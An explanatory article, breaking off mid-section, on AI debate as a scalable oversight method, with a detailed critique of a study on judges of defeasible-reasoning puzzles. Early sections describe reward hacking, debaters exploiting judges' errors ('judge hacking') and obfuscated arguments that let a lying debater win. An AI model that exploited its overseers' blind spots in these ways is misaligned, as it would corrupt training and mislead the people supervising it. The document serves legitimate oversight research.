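# Fitting AI debate protocols to the capability and reasoning habits of the models in them

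## How a debate protocol works and what capability means in it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Developers use the verdict to check or train debaters that are stronger than the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to train systems whose work they cannot assess unaided. Debate belongs to scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

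The need for debate comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. In the AI-feedback version, another model rates the answers. Either way, the rater must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. On easy tasks a person can show the system what to do, and on somewhat harder ones the person can still recognise a good result. Irving and colleagues point out that answers to even harder tasks can have flaws too subtle for the person to find.

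Training on unreliable ratings slows a model's learning and can also teach it to exploit its judge's systematic errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens, with the model's reward rising while its work gets worse. The corresponding failure in debate is called judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) counts people's prior beliefs and biases among the errors that an advanced system may learn to exploit.

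### One debate, from question to verdict

A hypothetical weather station has a program that should return the highest temperature in a given week. The program starts with a stored value of zero, goes through the readings one by one, and replaces the stored value with any reading that exceeds it. A small model has to decide whether the program is correct, and at first it finds nothing wrong.

Two larger models now debate. The first argues that the program is correct because it checks every reading and keeps the largest. The second objects that the program fails when every reading is below zero. If the readings run from −9 to −3 degrees, it returns 0, a temperature the station never recorded. The first replies that the comparison in the loop is sound. The second agrees but says the error is in the starting value. The judge now only has to work out whether −3 is greater than 0, instead of assessing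 the whole program, and it rules against the program.

Before a debate begins, a designer decides who argues what, what evidence they can use, how many turns they get, what instructions they receive, who judges, and which verdicts are possible. These choices make up the debate protocol, and the designer can change any of them.

The designer may assign the debaters opposite positions, which forces one of them to defend a falsehood, or may leave some choice. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer, which writes and defends an answer, and a critic, which may agree or disagree.

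A protocol's rules on evidence determine what the debaters can show and what the judge can check. In many reading-comprehension debates, only the debaters see the text, and a tool shows the judge whether a quotation appears in it. Turns vary in number, length and order. The debaters can speak simultaneously, each seeing only earlier rounds, or one after the other, so that the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to hold the attention of human judges.

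The judge follows instructions that define what counts as winning, such as Irving and colleagues' sample, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge may be one person, one model or a panel, and may be allowed to question the debaters, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In most protocols the judge gives one of two verdicts, even when the question has more than two possible answers. One example is *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), a small independent project on logic puzzles with conflicting rules. Each puzzle had three possible answers (proved, disproved or unknown), but the two debaters defended only two of them, and the judge chose between those two.

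Researchers also use "debate" for a different procedure in which, to get better answers, several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. In debate as an oversight method, the models that argue have no vote. A separate judge, or a panel of judges that may vote, makes the decision and usually could not have produced the answer.

### The claim that lies are easier to refute than to sustain

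In the original game, both debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

"AI safety via debate" (2018) illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali may seem better because it is warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater makes the point that would overturn the last statement instead of listing everything about beaches, prices and weather. The debate therefore follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments and ends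 at a statement the judge can assess. A debater defending a false answer has to withstand whichever line of argument the opponent picks, and the opponent needs only one that exposes the error. If this is true, honesty should be the winning strategy for well-trained debaters. The paper supports this hope with an analogy to complexity theory.

The judge must assess the final disputed step correctly and be willing to give up a belief held before the debate, but need not understand the whole subject. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the judge may never be persuaded of the truth. The judge must also accept that one refuted point can defeat an answer, even when its defender made other, more moving points. Competitive debating teaches the opposite habit, since it penalises a speaker who leaves arguments unanswered. The judge should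 reward a debater who admits ignorance only if the debater can show that the question cannot be settled within the debate.

The debaters have to be roughly equal in capability too. If one is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides mostly solves this problem, but it doesn't reduce the gap in capability between the debaters and the judge.

Irving and colleagues called it an empirical claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and there are good reasons to doubt that it holds everywhere. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts the main objection, which Barnes and Christiano raised in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. A debater on the wrong side can build a long, complicated argument to which the honest debater has no short reply. A defender of the weather program might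 have done this if the program had been forty thousand lines long. The claim concerns optimal debaters, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* notes that even strong human debaters sometimes misread the story they are arguing about. The original theory also gave the honest side an unrealistic amount of computation, a weakness that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to repair in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The claim is best read as true for some combinations of debaters, judge and task, and the protocol helps determine which.

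### What to compare a debate with

A judge who reaches the right verdict in 80 of 100 debates may have known 80 of the answers already, so that score alone doesn't show whether the debates helped.

In the first comparison, direct question answering, the judge answers the question without any debaters. Carro and colleagues make the same comparison by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence score before the debate starts, so that each judge serves as its own baseline. In the second comparison, consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, usually while the judge asks it questions. This resembles ordinary feedback training, in which a model makes its case and a rater scores it. The difference between the results of debate and consultancy shows what the opponent adds.

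Each baseline has a weakness. When the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, a judge working alone lacks the facts as well as the arguments, so debate may win merely by supplying facts. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested a judge with access to the full article. Consultancy is easy to beat because, in its standard form, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this baseline amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

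"Open consultancy" lets the consultant choose its answer, which is fairer but brings in a new difficulty. If the consultant is right nine times in ten, a judge who believes everything it is told will be right nine times in ten as well, with no oversight going on at all. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that exposes such a judge. The model argues once for the true answer and once for the false one, and

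agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where each *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model is defending at the time. The two need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. A judge who believes the honest speaker with probability 0.8 and the liar with probability 0.6 yields about 0.29. The judge who believes everyone yields zero.

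Elasky and colleagues use "Direct QA" for a model solving a task from scratch, which measures how hard the task is for that model. The label can be mistaken for an unaided judge. Their nearest equivalent to that is a condition in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no argument for it.

### Three things that "capability" can mean

A researcher who reports that debate works better with "more capable" models may mean any of three things by capability. The coarsest is the capability tier, a grouping by general benchmark scores. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* put Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash in a moderate tier and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o in a high one, based on broad knowledge and reasoning tests such as MMLU. Tiers are convenient but go out of date quickly, and all five models are now well behind the frontier. Carro and colleagues similarly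 used public leaderboards to choose debaters that rank above their judges. They argue that leaderboard rank covers many abilities at once, including persuasion, but concede that it is a limited measure.

A capability gap is the difference between debater and judge in a measured skill on the task. Its size can vary widely even among pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues paired Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge on abstract grid puzzles, of which the models solved 62.5% and 12.5% on their own. On programming problems they paired two Qwen models that solved 73.7% and 65.2%. The first gap is about six times the second. Researchers can also create a gap by hiding a text from the judge or by giving only the debaters a calculator, but lacking a document is a different limitation from being unable to follow a proof. A gap can also change during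 training. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the model being trained started slightly below its judge at solving mathematics problems and soon overtook it.

The third meaning of capability is skill in one role. Solving a problem, finding the fault in someone else's solution and judging an argument about it are separate abilities, and a model can be good at finding faults but poor at solving problems. The debater models of Elasky and colleagues solved roughly 60 to 74% of the tasks but scored 76 to 91% when they only had to check an answer. A benchmark score combines these abilities, whereas a debate gives each model only one role.

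Two judges with equal scores may still have different reasoning patterns, or recurring ways of reaching a verdict. Given the same debate about the weather program, one judge compares the reading of −3 with the stored zero and sees that the program fails. Another summarises the debate without checking anything in it. It writes that one side stressed the completeness of the loop while the other raised concerns about cold weeks, finds the first account more thorough, and accepts the program.

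### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A proposer–critic debate ends with the judge accepting or rejecting an answer that is either correct or incorrect, so each verdict falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, which here is (63 + 12) / 100, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which here is 18 / 30, or 60%. This judge's accuracy looks respectable even though it accepts most wrong answers.

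Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies). For correct answers, precision is 63 / 81 and recall is 63 / 70, so F1 is 0.83. For wrong answers, precision is 12 / 19 and recall is 12 / 30, so F1 is 0.49. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.66.

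If the judge accepted every answer, accuracy would fall only to 70%, because most of the answers are correct, but the F1 for wrong answers would drop to zero and macro-F1 to 0.41. Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 for this reason, since a consultant with no opponent tends to lead the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues, in their work on training, use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from all four cells of the table and is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The judge in the table scores about 0.35 on this measure.

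The two kinds of error also differ in how they affect a model in training. When a judge rejects a correct answer, the model loses a reward it had earned, but when a judge accepts a wrong answer, the reward reinforces flawed reasoning. In debates where each side defends one of two fixed answers, every mistake is a choice of the wrong answer, so accuracy alone is usually enough to measure the judge, provided that the correct answer appears first as often as second.

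## An experiment in which stronger judges did worse

In *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged debates less accurately than Claude 3.5 Haiku did, even though Haiku is the smaller and weaker model, and less accurately than Sonnet had answered the same puzzles alone. The author called this "capability inversion" and argued that designers should match a debate protocol to the models that use it.

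One person did the study in four weeks for a course at BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, published it in early 2025 and revised it heavily that October. It is still worth examining closely because it directly addresses whether a protocol should suit its models and includes enough figures for readers to check the answer, though the figures do not support most of that answer.

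### The puzzles and the debates

The puzzles come from *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for testing defeasible reasoning, in which a higher-priority rule can overturn the conclusion of a lower-priority one. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules about an invented board game and ranks some of the rules. The task is to decide whether a statement follows. The answer is "proved" if it does, "disproved" if its opposite follows, and "unknown" if neither does.

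In one easy puzzle, a bison persuades a dolphin and an akita swears to a flamingo. Under one rule, the dolphin then hides its cards from the crow. Under another, the akita destroys the crow's wall. A third rule gives the crow a photograph of a poodle once both have happened, so the statement that the crow gets the photograph is proved.

A program writes each puzzle backwards from the question. At each step it adds a rule that supports the conclusion, and then may add one that supports the opposite conclusion, with probability 0.2 in the low-conflict set and 0.8 in the high-conflict set. Many puzzles also leave out a piece of general knowledge, such as the fact that Ankara is in Turkey. Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues found that every model they tested on these sets in 2023 was less accurate when conflicts were more common.

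The experiment used 60 low-conflict and 60 high-conflict puzzles, with the three answers, "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", equally common. Five models first solved the puzzles alone, choosing among all three answers, to set their baselines. Haiku then debated Haiku, and Sonnet debated Sonnet, in debates of three rounds. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other argued for "disproved" when the correct answer was "proved", for "unknown" when it was "disproved", and for "proved" when it was "unknown".

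Each debate ran twice with the sides swapped, so each judge gave 240 verdicts on the Haiku debates and 240 on the Sonnet debates. The exception was DeepSeek V3, which gave only 81 verdicts on the Sonnet debates because its server was slow. The format, including a tool that checks quotations, follows the one that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used for questions about short stories.

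### What the author found

| Debaters | Judge | Tier | Alone (%) | As judge (%) | Change (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | moderate | 45.8 | 67.5 | +21.7 | < 0.001 |
| Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 (81 verdicts) | high | 64.2 | 79.0 | +14.8 | 0.029 |
| Sonnet | GPT-4o | high | 60.0 | 65.8 | +5.8 | 0.223 |
| Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | high | 69.2 | 61.3 | −7.9 | 0.053 |
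| Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | moderate | 60.8 | 50.8 | −10.0 | 0.026 |
| Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | moderate | 45.8 | 59.2 | +13.3 | 0.002 |
| Haiku | DeepSeek V3 | high | 57.5 | 63.7 | +6.2 | 0.180 |
| Haiku | GPT-4o | high | 60.0 | 65.4 | +5.4 | 0.263 |
| Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | high | 69.2 | 55.8 | −13.3 | 0.001 |
| Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | moderate | 60.8 | 47.1 | −13.7 | 0.002 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which compares two sets of right and wrong answers to the same questions. The test ignores questions where the model was right both times or wrong both times, and measures how unevenly the rest split. When Haiku judged the Sonnet debates, 80 of its answers went from wrong to right and 28 went from right to wrong. The study reports the 28 as its test statistic, and the 80 can be worked out from the totals. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least that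 uneven if debate made no difference.

Haiku had the lowest baseline and gained the most, while Sonnet had the highest baseline and lost accuracy in both sets of debates. To find out why, the author examined 37 verdicts on the Sonnet debates where Sonnet was wrong and Haiku was right, and named three failure modes. Some verdicts showed more than one failure mode, so the counts add up to 43.

In abstraction escalation (18 verdicts), Sonnet reasoned about which rules outranked others when it only had to check whether each rule's conditions held. It did this even when the ranked rules had no bearing on each other. In uncertainty compounding (14 verdicts), it treated each inference as a new source of doubt and concluded "unknown" although the facts and rules gave a clear answer. In verification paralysis (11 verdicts), it rejected a sound argument because the debater had not backed one step with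 a verified quotation, even when that step followed from verified facts. According to the author, Haiku accepted an argument if its logic looked sound.

The author suspects that training on human feedback teaches stronger models to hedge and look for exceptions, habits that help in conversation but hurt in a formal puzzle. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Capability tier does not sort the results

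The table doesn't support the idea that greater capability made models worse at judging, because accuracy didn't consistently fall in the high tier or rise in the moderate tier. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a moderate-tier model like Haiku, fell to about the accuracy of random guessing in both sets of debates. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both became more accurate, though they are in the high tier with Sonnet.

The high-tier models were also the better judges on average. On the Haiku debates, they were right 62% of the time and the moderate tier 53%. On the Sonnet debates, GPT-4o and Sonnet averaged 64%, and Haiku and Gemini 59%. Including DeepSeek's 79% would widen that difference, but its 81 verdicts covered easier puzzles. On its own, DeepSeek solved 64.2% of those puzzles but only 57.5% of the full set.

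Only two of the ten pairings had a judge from a lower tier than the debaters, as oversight requires: Haiku and Gemini judging the Sonnet debates. Haiku gained more on those debates than any other judge in the study, while Gemini lost ten points. A designer who knew only the two judges' tier could not have predicted which one debate would help.

Work on other tasks also suggests that stronger judges don't do worse. Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three judges, and the strongest, GPT-4-Turbo, was the most accurate whichever debaters took part. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate outperformed consultancy when the judge's capability was above a threshold.

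### Two answers instead of three

The table compares each model's accuracy alone with its accuracy as a judge, but the two tasks differ. A guess among the three answers was right a third of the time, while a judge's guess between two debaters was right half the time. The companion app, *AI Debate Simulator*, works in the same way, with two assigned positions and a judge that names the winner. (The study's finding that judges scored 0% when neither debater defended the truth also follows from this restriction.)

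A rough correction is possible, though the study does not make one. Suppose a model alone is right with probability *p* and spreads its errors evenly, so that each wrong answer has probability (1 − *p*)/2. Now remove one wrong answer and let the model keep its relative preference between the other two. Its probability of being right becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

This adjusted baseline estimates how often the model would have been right if it had faced the judge's two options without hearing a debate.

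| Judge | Adjusted baseline (%) | Judging Haiku debates (%) | Judging Sonnet debates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.8 | 59.2 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 73.0 (78.2 on the 81) | 63.7 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.8 | 55.8 | 61.3 |

Only two of the ten results exceed the adjusted baseline, both on Sonnet debates. DeepSeek exceeds it by less than one verdict out of 81. Haiku exceeds it by about 11 verdicts out of 240, which could easily be chance. Against the adjusted baseline, GPT-4o's small gains become losses of nine or ten points, and Haiku's apparent gain of 13 points on its own debates becomes a small loss.

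The correction depends on how a model's errors are distributed. A more lenient version assumes that a model guesses at random between the other two answers when its preferred answer is no longer available. The adjusted baseline is then (1 + 3*p*)/4, or 59.4% for Haiku and 76.9% for Sonnet. Haiku and DeepSeek exceed it by a wider margin on the Sonnet debates, but every other result is still below it.

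A model's errors may also cluster on one answer. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gave several models longer puzzles of the same type, which needed six to eight steps of reasoning. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 82.4% of the time, although that was correct for only a third of the puzzles. Suppose a model errs only by answering "unknown" when the truth is "proved" or "disproved", and that its errors divide equally between the two. The debates offered "unknown" as the wrong option only when the truth was "disproved", so the model would avoid half of these errors without any help from the debaters. The adjusted baseline would then be (1 + *p*)/2, which is 72.9% for Haiku, and no judge in the study would exceed its own adjusted baseline.

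Haiku scored 67.5% as a judge on the Sonnet debates. Its fair baseline on those debates could be anywhere from about 59% to 73%, depending on which mistakes it made when working alone, and the published tables don't show which those were. The reported gain of 21.7 points could therefore really be anything from a gain of about eight points to a loss of about five.

### Quotations instead of the full puzzle

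A model working alone had every fact and rule in front of it. The study does not specify what the judges could read, but they seem to have seen only the debate and the quotations in it. That would match the format of Khan and colleagues, in which the judge has no access to the text under discussion. It would also fit one of the printed verdicts, in which Sonnet discounts a step because nobody had quoted Rule 1, which a judge with the whole puzzle could have read.

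If so, the study compared its judges with the wrong baseline. Khan and colleagues used two baselines. Model judges that saw the question and the two answers but no story were right 48% of the time, and debate raised this to 76%. A judge who could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. The puzzle study's baseline corresponds to the judge with the whole story, and against that baseline Khan and colleagues' debates would have looked harmful too.

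Losing access to the rules also hurts a model more if it can use them. Sonnet solved 69.2% of the puzzles alone, so its accuracy had plenty of room to fall. Haiku solved 45.8%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Even if the two were equally good at judging arguments, one would expect roughly this result, with Sonnet's accuracy falling and Haiku's rising.

The comparison has two flaws: having fewer answers made the judge's task easier, and having fewer rules made it harder. We can't tell from the published figures how large each effect was, so the "change" column doesn't measure how much debate helped or harmed a judge. If Haiku had only the quotations, its result is better than it looks, because it did as well as it had with the full puzzle.

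A separate problem is that the significance tests treat 240 verdicts on 120 puzzles as independent. Swapping the sides of a debate cancels any preference for the first debater, but it does not produce a new puzzle. The baselines also seem to count each solo answer twice, because every total out of 240 is even. A conservative correction is to halve the counts, which assumes that both versions of a debate always led to the same verdict. Haiku's improvement over its raw baseline on the Sonnet debates is then still significant, at 40 against 14, but Gemini's loss on those debates is not, at 33 against 21 (*p* ≈ 0.13). The true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these figures and the published ones.

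In discussing models that judge their own debates, the author also mistakenly gives *p* = 0.0014 for Sonnet's decline. That figure is for Sonnet judging the Haiku debates. For Sonnet judging its own debates, the results table gives 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and elsewhere the author correctly calls that result non-significant. The error matters because the contrast between a weaker model that benefits from its own debates and a stronger one that does worse with them is central to the author's argument.

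### Haiku and Sonnet on the same debates

The study's best evidence that stronger judges did worse is its direct comparison of Haiku with Sonnet. Haiku gave 162 correct verdicts on the Sonnet debates and Sonnet gave 147. This comparison avoids the trouble with baselines because both models judged the same debates with the same information and the same two options.

The author examined the 37 verdicts where only Haiku was right. The totals imply another 22 where only Sonnet was right, which the author doesn't discuss. A split of 37 to 22 gives *p* ≈ 0.07 on McNemar's test, even before any allowance for the swapped debates. On the Haiku debates, the split was 39 to 31 (*p* ≈ 0.40). Haiku may be the better judge of these puzzles, but the study doesn't establish that.

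Looking only at Haiku's wins also makes the failure modes hard to interpret, because Haiku might show the same faults in the 22 verdicts it got wrong. A right verdict doesn't show that the reasoning was sound either, particularly with only two options. In 2023, Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues checked the proofs behind models' correct answers and found that models often reached the right label through an invalid proof.

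In 22 of the 37 verdicts that Haiku won, the truth was "disproved" and the wrong option was "unknown", although only a third of the puzzles were of this kind. The author attributes this to a tendency in Sonnet to retreat into uncertainty, but a reluctance in Haiku to answer "unknown" might explain it equally well. A judge with that reluctance would do well when "unknown" was the wrong option and badly when it was the right one, and only one of Haiku's 37 wins came from a puzzle whose answer was "unknown". Examining the 22 other verdicts, which Sonnet won, would help settle this. If most of them came from "unknown" puzzles, the two judges would differ mainly in which answer they favor when unsure.

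The figures by level of conflict don't fit the author's explanation very well either. If rankings between rules confused Sonnet, its score should have fallen most where rules conflicted most. When Sonnet judged its own debates, its score fell by 7.9 points overall but by 6.7 on the high-conflict puzzles, which implies a fall of about 9 on the low-conflict ones. Also, 18 of the 37 verdicts came from high-conflict puzzles and 19 from low-conflict ones.

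The counts of each failure mode need similar caution. The author added them in the October revision without explaining how a verdict qualified for a category, and the page still includes an earlier remark that systematic analysis of these cases was out of scope. The author's worked example of a high-conflict puzzle, about whether a mermaid reveals a secret, seems to contain the error attributed to Sonnet. It lets a higher-ranked rule decide the answer, although one of that rule's conditions has no supporting fact in the puzzle as printed. The example shows how easily a careful person can misjudge such cases by hand, but it does not affect the accuracy figures if, as the design suggests, the correct answers came from the dataset.

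### Reasoning patterns in place of capability

All four judges with complete data were more accurate on the Sonnet debates than on the Haiku debates, a result that does not depend on the baselines. Haiku's accuracy as a judge rose by 8.3 points, Sonnet's by 5.4 and Gemini's by 3.8, while GPT-4o's barely changed. The differences are small, but they are consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

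The author's broader idea also still stands as a hypothesis if it concerns reasoning patterns rather than capability. The author comes close to saying this, suggesting at several points that how a model reasons may matter more than how capable it is. A judge that tries to verify every step will struggle under a protocol that shows it only selected quotations. A judge that answers "unknown" when in doubt will struggle whenever "unknown" is an option but the wrong one. Both are mismatches between a habit and a rule of the debate, and a model at any level of capability could have either habit.

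Models also tend to answer "unknown" without any debate, and more capable models do not always do so more often. On the longer puzzles of Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, the small Gemma 2 27B answered "unknown" 77.6% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1, which solved the most puzzles, did so only 39.7% of the time. The researchers attribute the excess "unknown" answers to failed searches, in which the model cannot find a proof that exists and concludes that there is none. A model that is too cautious about certainty would give the same answer for a different reason. Training can also produce the opposite habit. One of the tuned models that Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues tested in 2023 recognised 268 "unknown" puzzles when they needed one step of reasoning but only 2 when they needed two, because it had begun to invent proofs.

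A simple experiment could separate these explanations. The same judge would see the same debates twice, once with only the quotations and once with every rule, and would also choose between the same two answers without a debate. If Sonnet did poorly because it could not verify a missing step, a judge like it should do better once it can look that step up. If it still answered "unknown" with every rule available, the cause would be a failed search or a tendency to give that answer, and showing the judge more evidence would not be enough to fix it.

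## Weighing rules against preferences: what to tell the judge

A judge that can read every rule of a puzzle still has to know what a ranking between two rules does. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* includes two puzzles in which someone seems to let a higher-ranked rule win even though it doesn't apply. Sonnet makes this mistake as the judge of the first puzzle, about a liger, and the author appears to make it in the second, about a mermaid. A short instruction might prevent the mistake, but it needs careful wording because a vague instruction can cause the opposite mistake.

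### What a priority does

Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues treat each puzzle as a defeasible theory, which is a triple

*T* = (*F*, *R*, *O*),

where *F* is a set of facts, *R* is a set of rules and *O* is a set of priorities between pairs of rules. The facts never contradict each other, and they always outrank conclusions drawn from the rules. In the paper's smallest example, the only fact is that Tweety is a penguin. Under the first rule penguins are birds, under the second birds fly, and under the third penguins do not fly. The third rule has priority over the second. The first two rules together lead to the conclusion that Tweety flies, the third leads to the opposite, and the priority settles it: Tweety does not fly.

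In a defeasible theory, unlike in ordinary deductive logic, a new fact can remove an old conclusion. Someone who knew only that Tweety was a bird would conclude that it flies, but would have to withdraw that conclusion after learning that Tweety was a penguin.

Suppose now that rule A leads to some statement and rule B leads to its opposite. There are four possibilities.

| Do A's conditions hold? | Do B's conditions hold? | What follows |
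|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The conclusion of whichever rule has priority |
| Yes | No | A's conclusion, whatever the ranking |
| No | Yes | B's conclusion, whatever the ranking |
| No | No | Neither, unless some other rule leads there |

The priority matters only in the top row, so it is a tie-break rather than a weight. A weight would matter in every row, and a high-ranked rule with most of its conditions met might beat a low-ranked rule with all of them met. In these puzzles, a rule has no effect unless all its conditions are met.

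In the top row, however, the priority is absolute, so a judge who learned to treat priorities as guidance would start getting that row wrong. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* faults Sonnet for treating preferences "as absolute overrides, not contextual guidance". That criticism is only half right, because Sonnet was wrong about when a priority matters but right about how much it matters once it does.

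### Two types of conflict

Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues sort conflicts by which rule supplies the answer. In a Type 1 conflict, the higher-priority rule does, so a solver who has established its conditions can ignore the opposing rule. In a Type 2 conflict, the lower-priority rule supplies the answer because the higher-priority rule fails to apply. The solver must then find at least one condition of the higher-priority rule that nothing establishes.

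One of the paper's sample puzzles is a Type 2 conflict. A frog has $81, a lion $48 and a dog $3. Under Rule 1, if the frog has more money than the other two combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields. Under Rule 2, an animal that attacks the cat's fields does not build a power plant there. Rule 2 has priority. The frog's $81 is more than the others' $51, so Rule 1 applies. The puzzle does not establish that the frog attacks the fields, so Rule 2 does not apply, and the answer is "proved".

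Small changes to this puzzle give the other two answers. If it also stated that the frog attacks the fields, both rules would apply, Rule 2 would take precedence, and the answer would be "disproved". If the frog had only $50, neither rule would apply and the answer would be "unknown". That last change is the paper's own example of how its program produces "unknown" puzzles. "Unknown" means that the facts and rules don't settle the question, regardless of how confident the solver feels.

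Type 2 conflicts are likely to be harder because a solver needs only one chain of reasoning to establish a condition, but must rule out every chain to show that nothing establishes it. The models tested in 2023 did slightly better on puzzles with mostly Type 1 conflicts, which is consistent with this. But the paper contradicts itself about which puzzles those were. It gives the probability of a Type 1 conflict in its three test sets as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, yet describes the first set as mostly Type 1. One of these must be a mistake. If it is the description, the result could point the other way, so the logical argument is better support for the claim than the measurement.

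The researchers' check of the proofs behind correct answers gives firmer evidence that conflicts themselves cause difficulty. All the models were fairly good at picking the relevant rules. PaLM 540B, which was given only worked examples, was poor at resolving conflicts between rules, and models tuned on the puzzles were much better. The worked examples covered both types of conflict, so showing a model of that period how to resolve them was not enough. Removing every "unknown" puzzle did not change the overall pattern of results.

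In one flawed proof, a tuned version of PaLM 62B dismissed a higher-ranked rule on the grounds that it could not prove that a dachshund had not captured an owl's king, although this followed directly from another rule. In another, PaLM 540B cited a priority that was not in its puzzle to settle a conflict that did not exist, and still gave the right answer. A judge can therefore be too quick either to dismiss a high-ranked rule or to accept one.

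### The liger puzzle

In the first puzzle from the debate study, a beetle captures the badger's king and tears down the fish's castle. A pelican has a hot chocolate and has invented a time machine. The question is whether the liger suspects the truthfulness of the goat.

| Rule | Condition | Conclusion | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An animal tears down the fish's castle and captures the badger's king | That animal wants to see the bear | Yes, to the beetle |
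| 2 | The pelican created a time machine | The pelican swears to the liger | Yes |
| 3 | The pelican swears to the liger, and the songbird does not hug the liger | The liger never suspects the goat | No |
| 4 | The pelican has a sharp object | The pelican swears to the liger | No |
| 5 | Some animal suspects the dalmatian | The pelican does not swear to the liger | No |
| 6 | Some animal wants to see the bear | The liger suspects the goat | Yes |

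Rule 3 has priority over Rule 6, and Rule 5 has priority over Rules 2 and 4.

The beetle has done both things that Rule 1 requires, so it wants to see the bear, and by Rule 6 the liger suspects the goat. Rule 3 would lead to the opposite conclusion and has priority, so the solver has to check both of its conditions. The first is met because the pelican swears to the liger by Rule 2. Rule 5 doesn't apply, because nothing shows that any animal suspects the dalmatian. The second condition is not met, because no fact or rule establishes that the songbird does not hug the liger. Rule 3 therefore does not apply, Rule 6 stands, and the answer is "proved". The puzzle has one Type 2 conflict inside another, so the solver has to settle the one about the pelican before it can finish checking Rule 3.

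One debater argued for "disproved" and the other for "proved". Sonnet ruled for "disproved". It took Rule 3's priority and its use of the word "never" as a sign of "a stronger overriding condition", and added that the rule's conditions seemed to be met. It did not discuss the songbird. Sonnet's list of verified quotations included a statement that Rule 5 prevents the pelican from swearing to the liger. If that were true, Rule 3's first condition would not have been met.

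Haiku correctly ruled for "proved", but it did not discuss the songbird either. It wrote that the beetle's actions "might indicate" a wish to see the bear, called Rule 6 the "more direct mechanism" and concluded that the evidence leaned toward "proved". The author credits Haiku with treating priorities as conditional, but its printed reasoning shows only that it weighed the two cases against each other.

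Both judges also missed a weakness in the losing case. According to Haiku's summary, the debater arguing for "disproved" suggested that Rule 5 stops the pelican from swearing. That undercuts Rule 3, the only rule that could lead to "disproved". A judge who listed each rule's conditions would have seen the contradiction.

### When silence counts as false

The answer about the liger depends on a convention that the printed puzzle leaves out. Many databases and timetables use the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated or derivable as false. For example, if a train isn't in the timetable, it doesn't run. Under this assumption, the songbird does not hug the liger, because nothing in the puzzle states or implies that it does. Rule 3 then applies and takes priority over Rule 6, so the answer becomes "disproved", which was Sonnet's answer.

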